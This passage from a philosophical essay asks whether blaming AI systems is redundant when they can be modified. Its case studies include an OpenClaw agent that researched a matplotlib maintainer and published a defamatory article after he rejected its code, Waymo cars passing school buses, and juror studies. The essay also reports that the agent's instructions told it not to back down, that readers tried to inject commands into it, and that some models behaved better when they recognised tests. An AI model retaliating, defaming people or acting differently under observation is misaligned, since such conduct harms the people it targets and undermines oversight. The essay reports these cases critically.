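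OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra rather than releasing it and relying on users' reproaches, or insisting that retraining had been good enough. A developer whose corrections have failed can usually do the same, return to an older version, or remove the permissions that make the fault dangerous. Each option has drawbacks. Withholding a model, for example, loses the company sales and deprives customers of whatever the model did well. But all three options work even on a model that would ignore a reproach, so the unreliability of retraining does not give a developer who can use them a reason to prefer blame.

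## An open-source maintainer facing an agent he could not modify

Scott Shambaugh could not retrain, roll back or restrict the AI agent that attacked him in February 2026, because it belonged to a stranger. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and he had turned down code that the agent submitted. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded by researching him online and publishing an article about his character. The article claimed that he was insecure and afraid of competition, presented invented details as fact and accused him of discrimination.

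### What people told the agent

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act online with little supervision. On 10 February, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, the agent submitted a change that seemed to make one operation in matplotlib about 36 per cent faster. Shambaugh had written up the task himself. He says this took longer than making the change would have, but the project sets aside easy tasks so that new programmers can learn how to contribute. It also requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit its volunteers' workload.

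The maintainer closed the request without reproach. DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, quotes his explanation that the agent's own website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was "intended for human contributors". About half an hour later, the agent posted a link to its article in the same discussion. It added, in a comment that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

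Other maintainers then replied. One remarked drily that AI agents were "now doing personal takedowns", according to Fuqua's *The Agentic Smack-Down*. Another, Hoffmann, explained that the beginners' tasks exist to teach people how to collaborate, and that agents make code easy to produce while volunteers still have to review it by hand. The project accepts code written with AI if a person has checked it first.

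This explanation seems to have had a brief effect. SAS's *A New Frontier for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent called a truce after a maintainer explained the policy, and then wrote another post about discrimination. The agent also published an apology, but by then its operator had also told it to behave better, so it is unclear which message produced the apology. The maintainers eventually locked the discussion. Shambaugh knew of no further attacks like the one on him, but the original article stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

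### What the operator did

Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator did so anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

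When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the complaints from matplotlib, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. One line of the operator's statement says the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the line is probably missing a "not".

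No outsider can verify this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the article on its own at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 per cent, and that a person wrote it while posing as an AI at 5 per cent. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the first possibility. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* presents a more sceptical view, that the evidence points to a careless person who had directed the agent to write hyperbolic posts. On any of these accounts, someone other than Shambaugh could have prevented the attack.

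OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called a "soul" document, which the operator and the agent can both edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right. The file continued, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down was added, so the agent may have written it.

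An agent with these instructions might well treat criticism as bullying and retaliate. It had already published an attack in response to a mere refusal. Its reaction to a stranger's criticism therefore depended partly on a file the stranger could not change.

Rathbun later wrote that a human subordinate can be "corrected, retrained, or terminated", whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused but thought it explained the underlying problem well. Operators can do more than that, though. Rathbun's operator could have deleted the line about standing down, taken away the agent's accounts or switched off the machine, but left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked for a shutdown, and the agent's account on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, went quiet.

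### Four positions around one agent

Gogoshin writes that AI systems "can be readily reformed" but does not say who can reform them. Access depends on both the person and the system, so four people can face the same agent with very different means of correcting it.

| Position | Corrective acts available | Is direct modification an option? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who controls the weights | Retrain or replace the model, restore an earlier version, add filters, cut off a customer | Yes, for every copy the developer runs |
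| Operator, who controls the instructions, memory and off switch | Rewrite the instructions, delete stored notes, remove permissions, change to another model, shut the agent down | Yes, for this agent, though often not for the weights |
| User, who controls only her side of the conversation | Correct or reproach the agent, start a new conversation, stop using it, complain to the company | No |
| Bystander, who controls none of these | Refuse the agent's work, block it, warn other people, complain to someone with access | No |

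One person can hold more than one position. Rathbun's operator was also its user, since the two exchanged short messages. Shambaugh was a bystander, but because Rathbun read replies to its code, he could give it text to read much as a user can. The woman nearly hit by the self-driving car had no similar way to communicate with it.

Some people apparently tried to do more through that channel. Two readers commenting on Shambaugh's third post said that others had filled the agent's pages with a phrase meant to make certain models refuse to continue, and one of them also reported many attempts to slip it new instructions. A stranger who succeeded would have changed the agent's behaviour without its operator's consent, which is hardly legal access, and nobody could have been sure what the agent would do next.

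The modifiability argument compares options available to one person. If a neighbour's car alarm goes off at night, switching it off with the key is better than ringing the neighbour's doorbell, but someone without the key cannot switch it off. An option that a person does not have cannot dominate one that she does. Blame was also not redundant for Shambaugh while the agent was still active, because there is no sign that anybody had modified it.

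If the modifiability argument holds for anyone in this dispute, it holds for the operator, who could modify the agent in every way except, perhaps, by retraining the models. The operator mildly reproached the agent by telling it to be more professional, although they were best placed to do something more effective. Deleting a few lines from the soul document, for example, would have taken about as long.

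Shambaugh could not modify the agent, so the objection that he should modify it instead of blaming it does not apply to him. He would still need a reason to blame it, and blame would have to do more good than the other things a bystander could try.

### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download these "open-weight" models, retrain them and run them privately. An operator who does this can modify their own copy as directly as a developer could, but no one can modify every copy.

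Suppose a company discovers that its open-weight model tends to attack people who criticise it, and publishes a corrected version. If 50,000 people are running the old version and 70 per cent of them switch, 15,000 will still be running the faulty one. Some of them will not have heard about the correction, and others may prefer a model that attacks its critics. The salon assistant's developer could fix a million copies with one patch only because it controlled them all.

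A person attacked by an agent could, with the right skills, download the same model and retrain her own copy until it never attacked anybody, but the agent that attacked her would behave exactly as before. Being able to modify a model doesn't let her modify an agent that somebody else has built with it.

Shambaugh welcomes the filters that large AI companies put on their chatbots, but says they won't help with open models running on personal computers. Outsiders don't know which models Rathbun used, or whether any had published weights. Because the operator kept switching models, a company that retrained its own model would have corrected Rathbun only while it ran on that model.

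Open weights make central correction less reliable, but that adds little to the case for reproaching the agents. A reproach also reaches only one agent at a time, and a bystander knows even less than the developer about where the other copies are. Public criticism can reach many operators at once. Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check on it, and Willison asked them not to let theirs do what this one had done. These appeals could make an operator more careful even if no company can control his copy. If they work, they affect operators in the way Schlick expected punishment to affect people who hear about it. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators changed anything as a result.

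### Reporting the agent to someone who can modify it

A defender of the modifiability argument can say that a bystander who can't modify an agent should ask someone who can. If a delivery company's agent keeps sending a woman rude messages, she can write to the company, which can change the agent's instructions that afternoon. She doesn't need to argue with the agent. Lemkin did roughly this when he complained publicly about Replit.

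Such a report corrects the agent only if it reaches the operator, the operator acts on it and the modification works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the delivery company, which gives the report about a 0.65 chance of success. For an anonymous operator who takes little interest, the first two chances might be 0.2 and 0.5, which lowers the chance of success to 0.08. Even if the modification were certain to work, that would rise only to 0.1. Progress in retraining may therefore make little difference to someone who can't find the operator or can't get him to care.

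Rathbun's operator was hard to reach and slow to act. The agent had passed on the complaints, so the operator already had the information a report would have contained. A neutral report relies on the recipient wanting to fix the fault. When the recipient knows about the fault and does little, blaming him may achieve more, because it gives him a reason to act that the information alone did not.

Anonymity weakens that pressure. Shambaugh contrasts his case with that of Ars Technica, a news site that covered his dispute and printed quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement about the error, and they knew whom to blame. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that the reporter apologised and the site retracted the article. Rathbun's anonymous operator could read all the criticism without losing a job or a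 reputation.

Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to whoever runs it. Such rules would make it easier to blame the operator. They would also make direct modification more useful to bystanders, who would know whom to ask for it.

In the meantime, a bystander can turn to the platform. GitHub could have removed the agent's account, but Shambaugh asked GitHub not to because he wanted to preserve a public record. A model company could also cut off a customer, but it would first have to learn that the customer's agent was running on its model, and in this case no outsider could have told it that.

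### Blocking the agent or answering it

If nobody with access responds, blocking the agent is usually better than blaming it. A block works even on an agent that would ignore a reproach, and it takes a maintainer a few seconds. Scientific Python, a community of open-source projects, states in its guide for contributors that "Maintainers should never have to argue with a bot." Hoffmann's point about the work of reviewing code also applies to quarrels, because an agent can produce a thousand words of complaint in minutes, at any hour, and a volunteer who wants to reply properly has to read them.

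A short correction may still be worth writing. Cogley's argument for correcting a robot on the spot applies where the maintainer knows a local rule that neither the operator nor the developer thought to mention, such as which tasks a project reserves for beginners. The agent's truce is slight evidence that correction can help, though one more post about discrimination followed it. If the agent repeats the mistake after one clear explanation, the maintainer has little reason to explain again.

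Matplotlib's maintainers could block Rathbun from their discussions, but that would not remove the attack it had published on its own website or stop it from bothering other projects. Ignoring the article would also have been risky. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who read Shambaugh's account or the full discussion were less likely to take the agent's side.

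He therefore had good reason to answer in public, and he had to persuade readers whether or not the agent noticed. In his posts, he explained why the project keeps easy tasks for beginners, and added that the maintainers had since decided the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. He also condemned what had happened, which served as a protest and showed other maintainers where he stood. None of this required readers to decide whether software can deserve blame.

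Reproaching the agent makes most sense when it reads replies and keeps notes, its operator is unreachable, and it could still harm people after being blocked. Rathbun nearly met all these conditions for several days. Even then, an angry message was risky because Rathbun had instructions to resist intimidation. A plain statement of what it had done wrong would probably have been safer.

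## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In 2025, driverless taxis owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Shambaugh never found out who ran the agent that attacked him, but everyone knew these cars were Waymo's. The company also writes their software and can update the whole fleet in days, so few real cases fit the modifiability argument better. Yet violations continued after Waymo had patched every affected car, and the people who complained mostly blamed the company.

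### Why the cars drove on

Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped and extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to figures from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

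Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused the fault until an update, in wide use from mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

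Altehenger and Menges's imaginary car prioritized speed over pedestrians. The software in Waymo's real cars prioritized making way for a school bus over staying stopped for the children getting off it. Waymo corrected that priority. As with GPT-4o's flattery, one update had brought out the fault and another was supposed to remove it.

Waymo installed the corrected software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall it filed on 10 December therefore didn't change the cars, but it put the fault on the public record, along with Waymo's claim to have fixed it, which the regulator could check.

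### Violations after the fix

Cameras on Austin's school buses record the vehicles that pass them, and the school district's police mail a ticket to the registered owner. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district reported the violations in a letter to Waymo's lawyers, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place.

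Those five violations are weaker evidence against the patch than the district supposed, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo finished installing the patch on 17 November, three days after the most recent violation on the district's list, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

That excuse does not apply to the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which FOX 7 Austin lists, or to another that the district reported on 14 January. By March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), six more than the November count. Those six came over about sixteen weeks that included the winter holidays. The rate fell from 1.5 violations a week to roughly 0.4, which fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but the violations had not stopped.

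Waymo linked only 12 tickets to the fault it had patched, so some of Austin's first 19 violations probably had other causes. At least one later violation also had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting.

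Correcting the software's ranking could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and a human assistant told it to go. The assistant needed correcting, which Waymo could do through ordinary training and criticism. The company could also change the software so that a car relies less on an assistant's answer, but that would be another patch with its own risks.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. That doesn't prove the patch failed, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that NHTSA had found 27 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix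 and 35 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have followed the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from three to one. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, but its cars could have passed buses without being cited. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the remedy was adequate.

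The premise that developers can reliably modify a system therefore holds only in part. But blaming the cars would not have helped, because they cannot understand blame. Where the patch fell short, Waymo had to choose between another patch, better instructions for the assistants, and keeping the cars off the road when children were around.

### What pressed the company

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," he said. About 98 per cent of the people who got such a ticket in the first semester did not get a second. This appears to support Schlick, since the penalty improves people's driving but not the machines'.

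The comparison is less fair than it looks. Most drivers with no previous ticket also go a whole semester without getting one, so many of the 98 per cent might have avoided another ticket anyway. Pickford also compared individual drivers with a fleet. If the district counted each Waymo car as a separate driver, few might be repeat offenders. It makes sense to count the fleet as one driver because the cars share their software, and a correction prompted by one car's mistake could reach them all. But a fleet also meets many more school buses than an ordinary commuter does, so a fair test would compare violations per bus encountered.

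Pickford's remark was about the cars, but the district made its demands of the company. In its November letter, it told Waymo to stop running the cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. "They did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," said the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Another critic in the same report criticized the company for "not listening" when its product could hurt children. One parent told FOX 7 Austin that the community was outraged.

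| Month in 2025 | Pressure from outside | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| September | Tickets that Waymo later linked to the fault began on the 25th | Its own monitoring picked up a case on the 22nd |
| October | NHTSA opened an investigation on the 17th | Engineers identified the cause, and a safety committee approved the fix on the 30th |
| November | The district demanded a pause on the 20th | It installed the fix by the 17th and kept operating in school hours |
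| December | NHTSA demanded further details by 20 January | It decided on a recall on the 2nd and filed it on the 10th |

Some of the pressure came from inside the company, whose monitoring found a case before the first of those tickets. NHTSA opened its federal investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. It noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely. The committee approved the repair thirteen days after the investigation opened, so outside pressure may have sped it up.

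The recall looks more like a response to the regulator. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the times the district requested, had developed a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. The email was calm and did not reproach Waymo, but it came from an official with legal powers. The dates do not prove that the email caused the decision, and Waymo says only that the board had reviewed information about the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses.

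The district had much less power. Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, and a state authorisation system did not begin until the end of May 2026. Like Shambaugh, the district could not change the software or order anyone to change it. It could supply videos, send tickets and complain, and it did all three.

### Whether fines and rules replace blame

If blame is for agents who cannot be reprogrammed, then in the Waymo case it belongs with the people who decide what the car does, rather than with the car. This fits Schlick's view that blame belongs with whoever's behaviour society needs to change. The members of a safety committee can't be patched like software, but a letter or the threat of a penalty can influence them.

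A forward-looking account of blame also helps identify what Waymo should answer for. Its engineers may not have been able to foresee that the August update would interact badly with an older feature. But by the end of October, the company knew the cause and had a fix that was not yet in every car, and it still sent cars out when children were boarding school buses. The patch fixed the cars but not whatever led the company to accept that risk. If Waymo handles the next fault the same way, children will again be exposed to it while engineers work on a fix.

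Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, defended the company by saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's buses had also recorded more than 7,000 violations, nearly all by vehicles other than Waymo's. A pause might have made some streets more dangerous if it had put Waymo's passengers into cars driven by people. But Peña's figure was the company's own and covered pedestrians in general, not children around school buses, so it does not show that refusing the pause was the safer choice.

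A critic could apply the modifiability argument to the company as well. If the law can change what a company does, anger at the company may be as redundant as anger at the car. This is surely right for some faults. A rule that kept driverless cars away from stopped school buses, with a penalty large enough to enforce it, would protect children whether or not anyone resented Waymo.

Each ticket was for $300, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo was paying about $450 a week, and it paid every ticket on time. To use an invented figure, suppose that taking the cars off the road for those eight hours each school day would have cost it $90,000 a week in fares. A company that cared only about money would then have agreed to the pause only if each ticket had cost more than $60,000. A $300 ticket may make a commuter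 more careful, but for a company with a fleet it is closer to a routine operating expense.

Lawmakers could set a larger fine, but they would first have to decide that Waymo's conduct was bad enough to warrant one, and public condemnation is one of the things that persuades them. Such blame is most useful before the right rule exists, and in a new industry writing that rule can take years. Texas's authorisation rules took effect nine months after the first violations of that school year.

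Even good rules don't give a regulator as much control over a company as Waymo has over its cars. Waymo can rewrite a ranking without the car's cooperation, but NHTSA has to ask Waymo what went wrong, rely largely on its answers and wait for it to act. The federal query into the November 2025 fix opened almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it. A company whose managers would be ashamed to endanger children may act before anyone forces it to.

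There is no direct evidence that shame had this effect on Waymo. Public criticism did not get the district the pause it wanted, and federal attention may explain the recall. Fines and rules probably deserve most of the effort, but blaming the company can help people obtain them and cover some of the gaps they leave. Blame is therefore a modest supplement to the law, though it still adds something while the tickets are only $300.

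### Punishing the machine or its owner

For some harms, there may be no person the law can punish. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, considers AI systems that do something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as buying illegal drugs, when nobody behind the system can be shown to have acted criminally. It argues that convicting the system itself is less absurd than it sounds, because courts already convict corporations and the law punishes some offences without proof of a guilty mind.

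Punishing AI could also bring benefits, in their view. Developers and owners would have a reason to take more care if they stood to lose a valuable system, and a conviction would publicly condemn the harm, which might matter to the victims. Their case for punishment rests largely on its future effects, and it does not depend on whether the system can suffer.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is still not justified. It would require radical changes to the law and might cause serious harm, including by leading people to treat machines as persons with claims of their own. They think modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the problem better. For example, lawmakers could make a named person responsible for supervising a system.

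In this reasoning, as in the modifiability argument, the reason to reject one response to AI is that a better one is available. But here the better response is a law aimed at people rather than a patch, so the conclusion would hold even if nobody could modify the system. The reasoning also fits the school-bus case. Destroying a Waymo car as punishment could deter only the company, which would lose the price of the car. A fine of the same amount would deter the company equally and leave a working car.

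The gap that worries Abbott and Sarch hardly arises in Austin, because the owner's name is on each robotaxi's registration. It is more likely to arise with an agent like Rathbun, because a law aimed at people would first need the tracing rules Shambaugh wants.

### Whether blaming the car protects the company

Some critics fear that blaming machines helps their makers avoid blame. If parents in Austin had blamed the cars for the violations, as they would a bad human driver, they might have demanded less from Waymo. The company did not encourage this. In announcing the recall, Peña said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", describing the cars' driving as Waymo's own.

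The three replies that Altehenger and Menges give to this worry do little to justify blaming Waymo's cars. They concede that the danger of shielding the guilty can outweigh their reason to blame a machine, and in Austin, blaming the cars could have shielded Waymo and was likely to do little good. Their point that sometimes no human being is blameworthy might apply to the first few violations, if nobody could have foreseen what the August update would do, but not once Waymo knew the cause and kept the cars running. The culprit was also within reach. A parent at a bus stop cannot talk to Waymo's managers while the car drives away, but the bus's cameras have recorded it, and she knows which company to complain to that afternoon.

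All three replies leave open how often blame for a machine actually replaces blame for its makers. This is a question for experiments.

### Where people put the blame

Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine. For a forward-looking theory, the wish to punish is therefore a poor guide to whether to punish, since even people who have that wish do not expect punishment to work.

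Lima and two colleagues later tested what makes people blame an AI system, its designer or its user. *Blaming Humans and Machines* reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in all, about systems that make consequential decisions. In the first, a simple explanation of the system's decision did not change how much participants blamed the system, its designer or its user. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, participants blamed the designer and the user more, but did not blame the system more.

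Across the three studies, how much participants blamed designers depended largely on how unfair the decision seemed, and how much they blamed users depended more on the harm it did. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended mainly on whether participants thought machines were suitable things to blame. This weakens the suggestion that developers can learn from blame aimed at a system. Waymo may learn more about the person complaining than about the car from such blame. Blame aimed at the company is more likely to vary with what went wrong.

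The results should somewhat reassure people who worry about shielding, because participants blamed designers and users heavily even when they also blamed the machine. But participants rated each party's blame separately, while a court often has to divide blame by percentage, so any share a juror assigns to one party leaves less for the others.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of division with 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each juror read two of four invented cases. The four included a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a company's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

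At first, 69 (36 per cent) of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. One of them showed the attitude that critics of blaming machines fear, giving the system 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and putting no separate blame on the company, which had not been "directly involved in the deletion".

What happened next depended on the participant. Three people had all given the victim of a leaked manuscript 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. Once the AI system was out of consideration, they made these choices:

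| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first participant moved all 15 points to the company. The second divided them roughly in proportion to each party's existing share. The third reduced the company's share, even though there were now 15 more points to divide, and raised the victim's from 10 to 25 per cent. Under a rule that simply subtracts the victim's share from the compensation, a victim with losses of $100,000 would receive $90,000 under the first participant's verdict and $75,000 under the third's.

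Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If the company should take on all the blame that jurors first assigned to its AI, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). If a proportional division like the second participant's is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The lower figure is the safer measure of shielding, because the higher one includes people who merely kept the other parties' shares in the same ratio.

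Neither figure shows that blaming the AI system caused the leakage. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault without the AI system as an option, so the third participant might have given the company a small share anyway. Participants also blamed the AI system most often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm, which suggests that blame for the system and its owner can rise together. And the participants decided alone and online, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other.

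The law can make a company bear the fault assigned to its machine, however people feel about machines. Nguyen and colleagues compare an AI system to an employee, whose share of fault the employer normally has to bear in full. Under a similar rule, the company would bear the 15 points that the third participant assigned to the machine, or any larger share she chose. Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change, under which a company or user that failed to take reasonable care with generative AI could have to pay the victim everything owed by the people at fault, including the other's share. That would help a victim when the other wrongdoer had no money, though the victim's own share of fault would still be deducted from the total.

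The four cases concerned generative AI, not cars, so they can't be used to predict what a jury would decide if a driverless taxi hit a child at a bus stop. The taxi might be empty, as the car that passed the bus on 12 January was, and then there would be no user to blame. If jurors blamed the car less without blaming the company more, they could shift the fault to the child for crossing without looking, or to the parent who let her cross alone.

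## Offenders whose brains could be treated

Courts already order some human offenders to take drugs that may change how they behave. *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders* (Shaw, 2016) gives two examples that several jurisdictions have used alongside prison or instead of it: methadone for people addicted to drugs, and "chemical castration", which lowers sex drive, for sex offenders. If blame is worthwhile only when there is no more direct way to change someone, better drugs should make blaming people less worthwhile too. Many people would resist that conclusion, and their reasons may count against the modifiability argument in general or only against applying it to humans.

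### What the drugs can do now

Courts have often made such treatment a condition of parole or early release, according to *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (2014), by the philosopher Thomas Douglas. The offender can refuse, but then he stays in prison. Critics such as Kari Vanderzyl call the choice "inherently coercive" and conclude that his consent is worthless.

The evidence that the drugs prevent crime is thin. Cochrane's *Drug treatments for sexual offenders or those at risk of offending* (2015), a review of the controlled trials available by July 2014, found only seven, with 138 male participants. Most of the men had been convicted of offences ranging from exhibitionism to rape. The trials were all more than 20 years old and lasted between three and thirteen months.

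Only two trials formally reported reoffending. In one, none of the 10 men who had psychological therapy and injections of a testosterone-lowering drug reoffended within two years, while one man who had only therapy relapsed. In the other, 3 of the 15 men who had therapy and took the drug by mouth reoffended, compared with 6 of the 12 who had only therapy. With such small groups, that difference could well be due to chance. Another five men in the second trial were supposed to take the drug without therapy, but all of them dropped out immediately, even though a court had ordered the treatment.

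The men's own reports suggest that the testosterone-lowering drugs may have made deviant sexual fantasies less frequent, but the drugs did not change what the fantasies were about. Some men gained a lot of weight, and one trial reported a notable increase in depression. Cochrane drew no firm conclusion about whether drugs reduce sexual offending.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Gonadotrophin-releasing hormone agonist treatment for sexual offenders* covers 12 studies of a newer type of drug, with 323 participants, and all 12 found some reduction in sexual functioning or risk. But Cochrane had found no controlled trials of these drugs, so most of that evidence is probably weaker. Culos, Di Grazia and Meneguzzo (2024), in *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, reviewed 28 studies of various drugs and found that effectiveness varied and the research was of poor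 quality. In one of the few recent randomised trials, held in Sweden, Landgren and colleagues (2020) gave 52 men with paedophilic disorder either a placebo or one dose of the drug degarelix, split between two injections. Two weeks later, the men given the drug scored lower on a combined measure of risk. However, the participants had all come forward for help, and the score measured risk rather than offences committed.

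These drugs are much less like retraining than they appear, because a man can stop taking his tablets, while a developer can change a model's weights whether or not the model would agree. The trials also don't show that treatment works better than blame. Most of the men had already been through the courts, so the trials could at best show what a drug adds after blame and punishment have failed.

### A cheap, safe and certain treatment

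Suppose a motorist has beaten up another driver in a quarrel over a parking space, and doctors have an injection that would stop him from ever attacking anyone in anger again. A single dose always works, costs as little as a flu jab and has no side effects. It would leave his memory, intelligence and affections as they were.

The injection is a better way to correct this man than prison, because it works whenever prison would have worked and costs far less. Reproaching him after the injection would also be redundant, since he would have no violent temper left to correct. A person who could be reprogrammed this easily would therefore be like the coding agent that can no longer write to live data. The claim that blame is efficient only for agents who cannot be reprogrammed holds in this part of the test.

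But Schlick wanted punishment to influence other people as well as the offender, and the injection might not influence them well. Suppose a town that threatens attackers with prison has 100 first assaults and 40 repeat assaults a year. The injection would prevent all 40 repeats. But if people became less careful because they faced only a painless injection, and first assaults rose above 140, the town would have more assaults than before. It might then have reason to punish or publicly condemn attackers it had already cured.

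Developers rarely need to punish one copy of an AI system to deter the others, because they can install a patch in every copy, including those that have not yet misbehaved. A state could get the same result with people only by treating everybody's brain in advance.

Dawkins's reasoning favours the injection, since he would have murderers fixed or replaced rather than made to suffer as payback. But he does not discuss consent, and the idea of replacing people shows why he needs to. Owners scrap cars that cost too much to repair, but hardly anyone who agrees with him about the causes of crime would want the state to do the same to murderers who cost too much to treat. His argument against payback needs a further principle about what may be done to people.

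His best reply is that he can add one, since he can believe that nobody deserves to suffer and still believe that people have rights. For example, a woman with appendicitis has the right to refuse an operation, and that right doesn't depend on what she deserves.

### Lewis and Morris on being treated as a person

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), the writer C. S. Lewis attacks the view that the only proper reasons for punishing a criminal are to deter others or to cure him. He points out that the cure would be as compulsory as any punishment. He also argues that desert is the only link between punishment and justice. People can ask whether a sentence is just because they can ask whether the offender deserved it, but they can judge a cure only by whether it works. Once nobody asks what the offender deserves, Lewis argues, the offender is no longer a person with rights but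 "a mere object, a patient, a 'case'".

Much of what Lewis feared follows from this step. Ordinary people are entitled to an opinion about what a thief deserves, but only experts can say whether he is cured, so the public loses its standing to protest. Unlike a sentence based on desert, treatment has no fixed length and continues until the experts are satisfied or the patient learns to fool them. Lewis also warned that a government could classify opinions it disliked as diseases. His example was religion, which one school of psychology already regarded as a neurosis.

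The perfect injection would remove the worry about endless detention, because the motorist could go home the same afternoon. He would also have no need to fake a cure, as some of OpenAI's models may have done by behaving better when they recognised a test. But the injection would increase the danger from governments. A state that wanted to cure people of their religion would be much more successful with a drug that always worked than with the therapy of the 1940s.

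The best reply to Lewis also comes from the woman with appendicitis. Her right to refuse an operation does not depend on her deserving anything, so dropping the idea of desert need not turn anyone into an object. The law could reserve the injection for people convicted of serious violence, let them appeal, and forbid any change beyond the one the court had named. Lewis might answer that these rules are worth little if the motorist still can't refuse. But then he is objecting to compulsion, and his objection would not apply to an injection the motorist could refuse.

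*Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to such an offer. *The various faces of vulnerability* gives two of the grounds: treatment can counteract the damage that punishment does, and offenders have a right to hope for renewed liberty. A man who has struggled with his temper for years might feel more insulted if the state withheld the injection than if it offered it to him.

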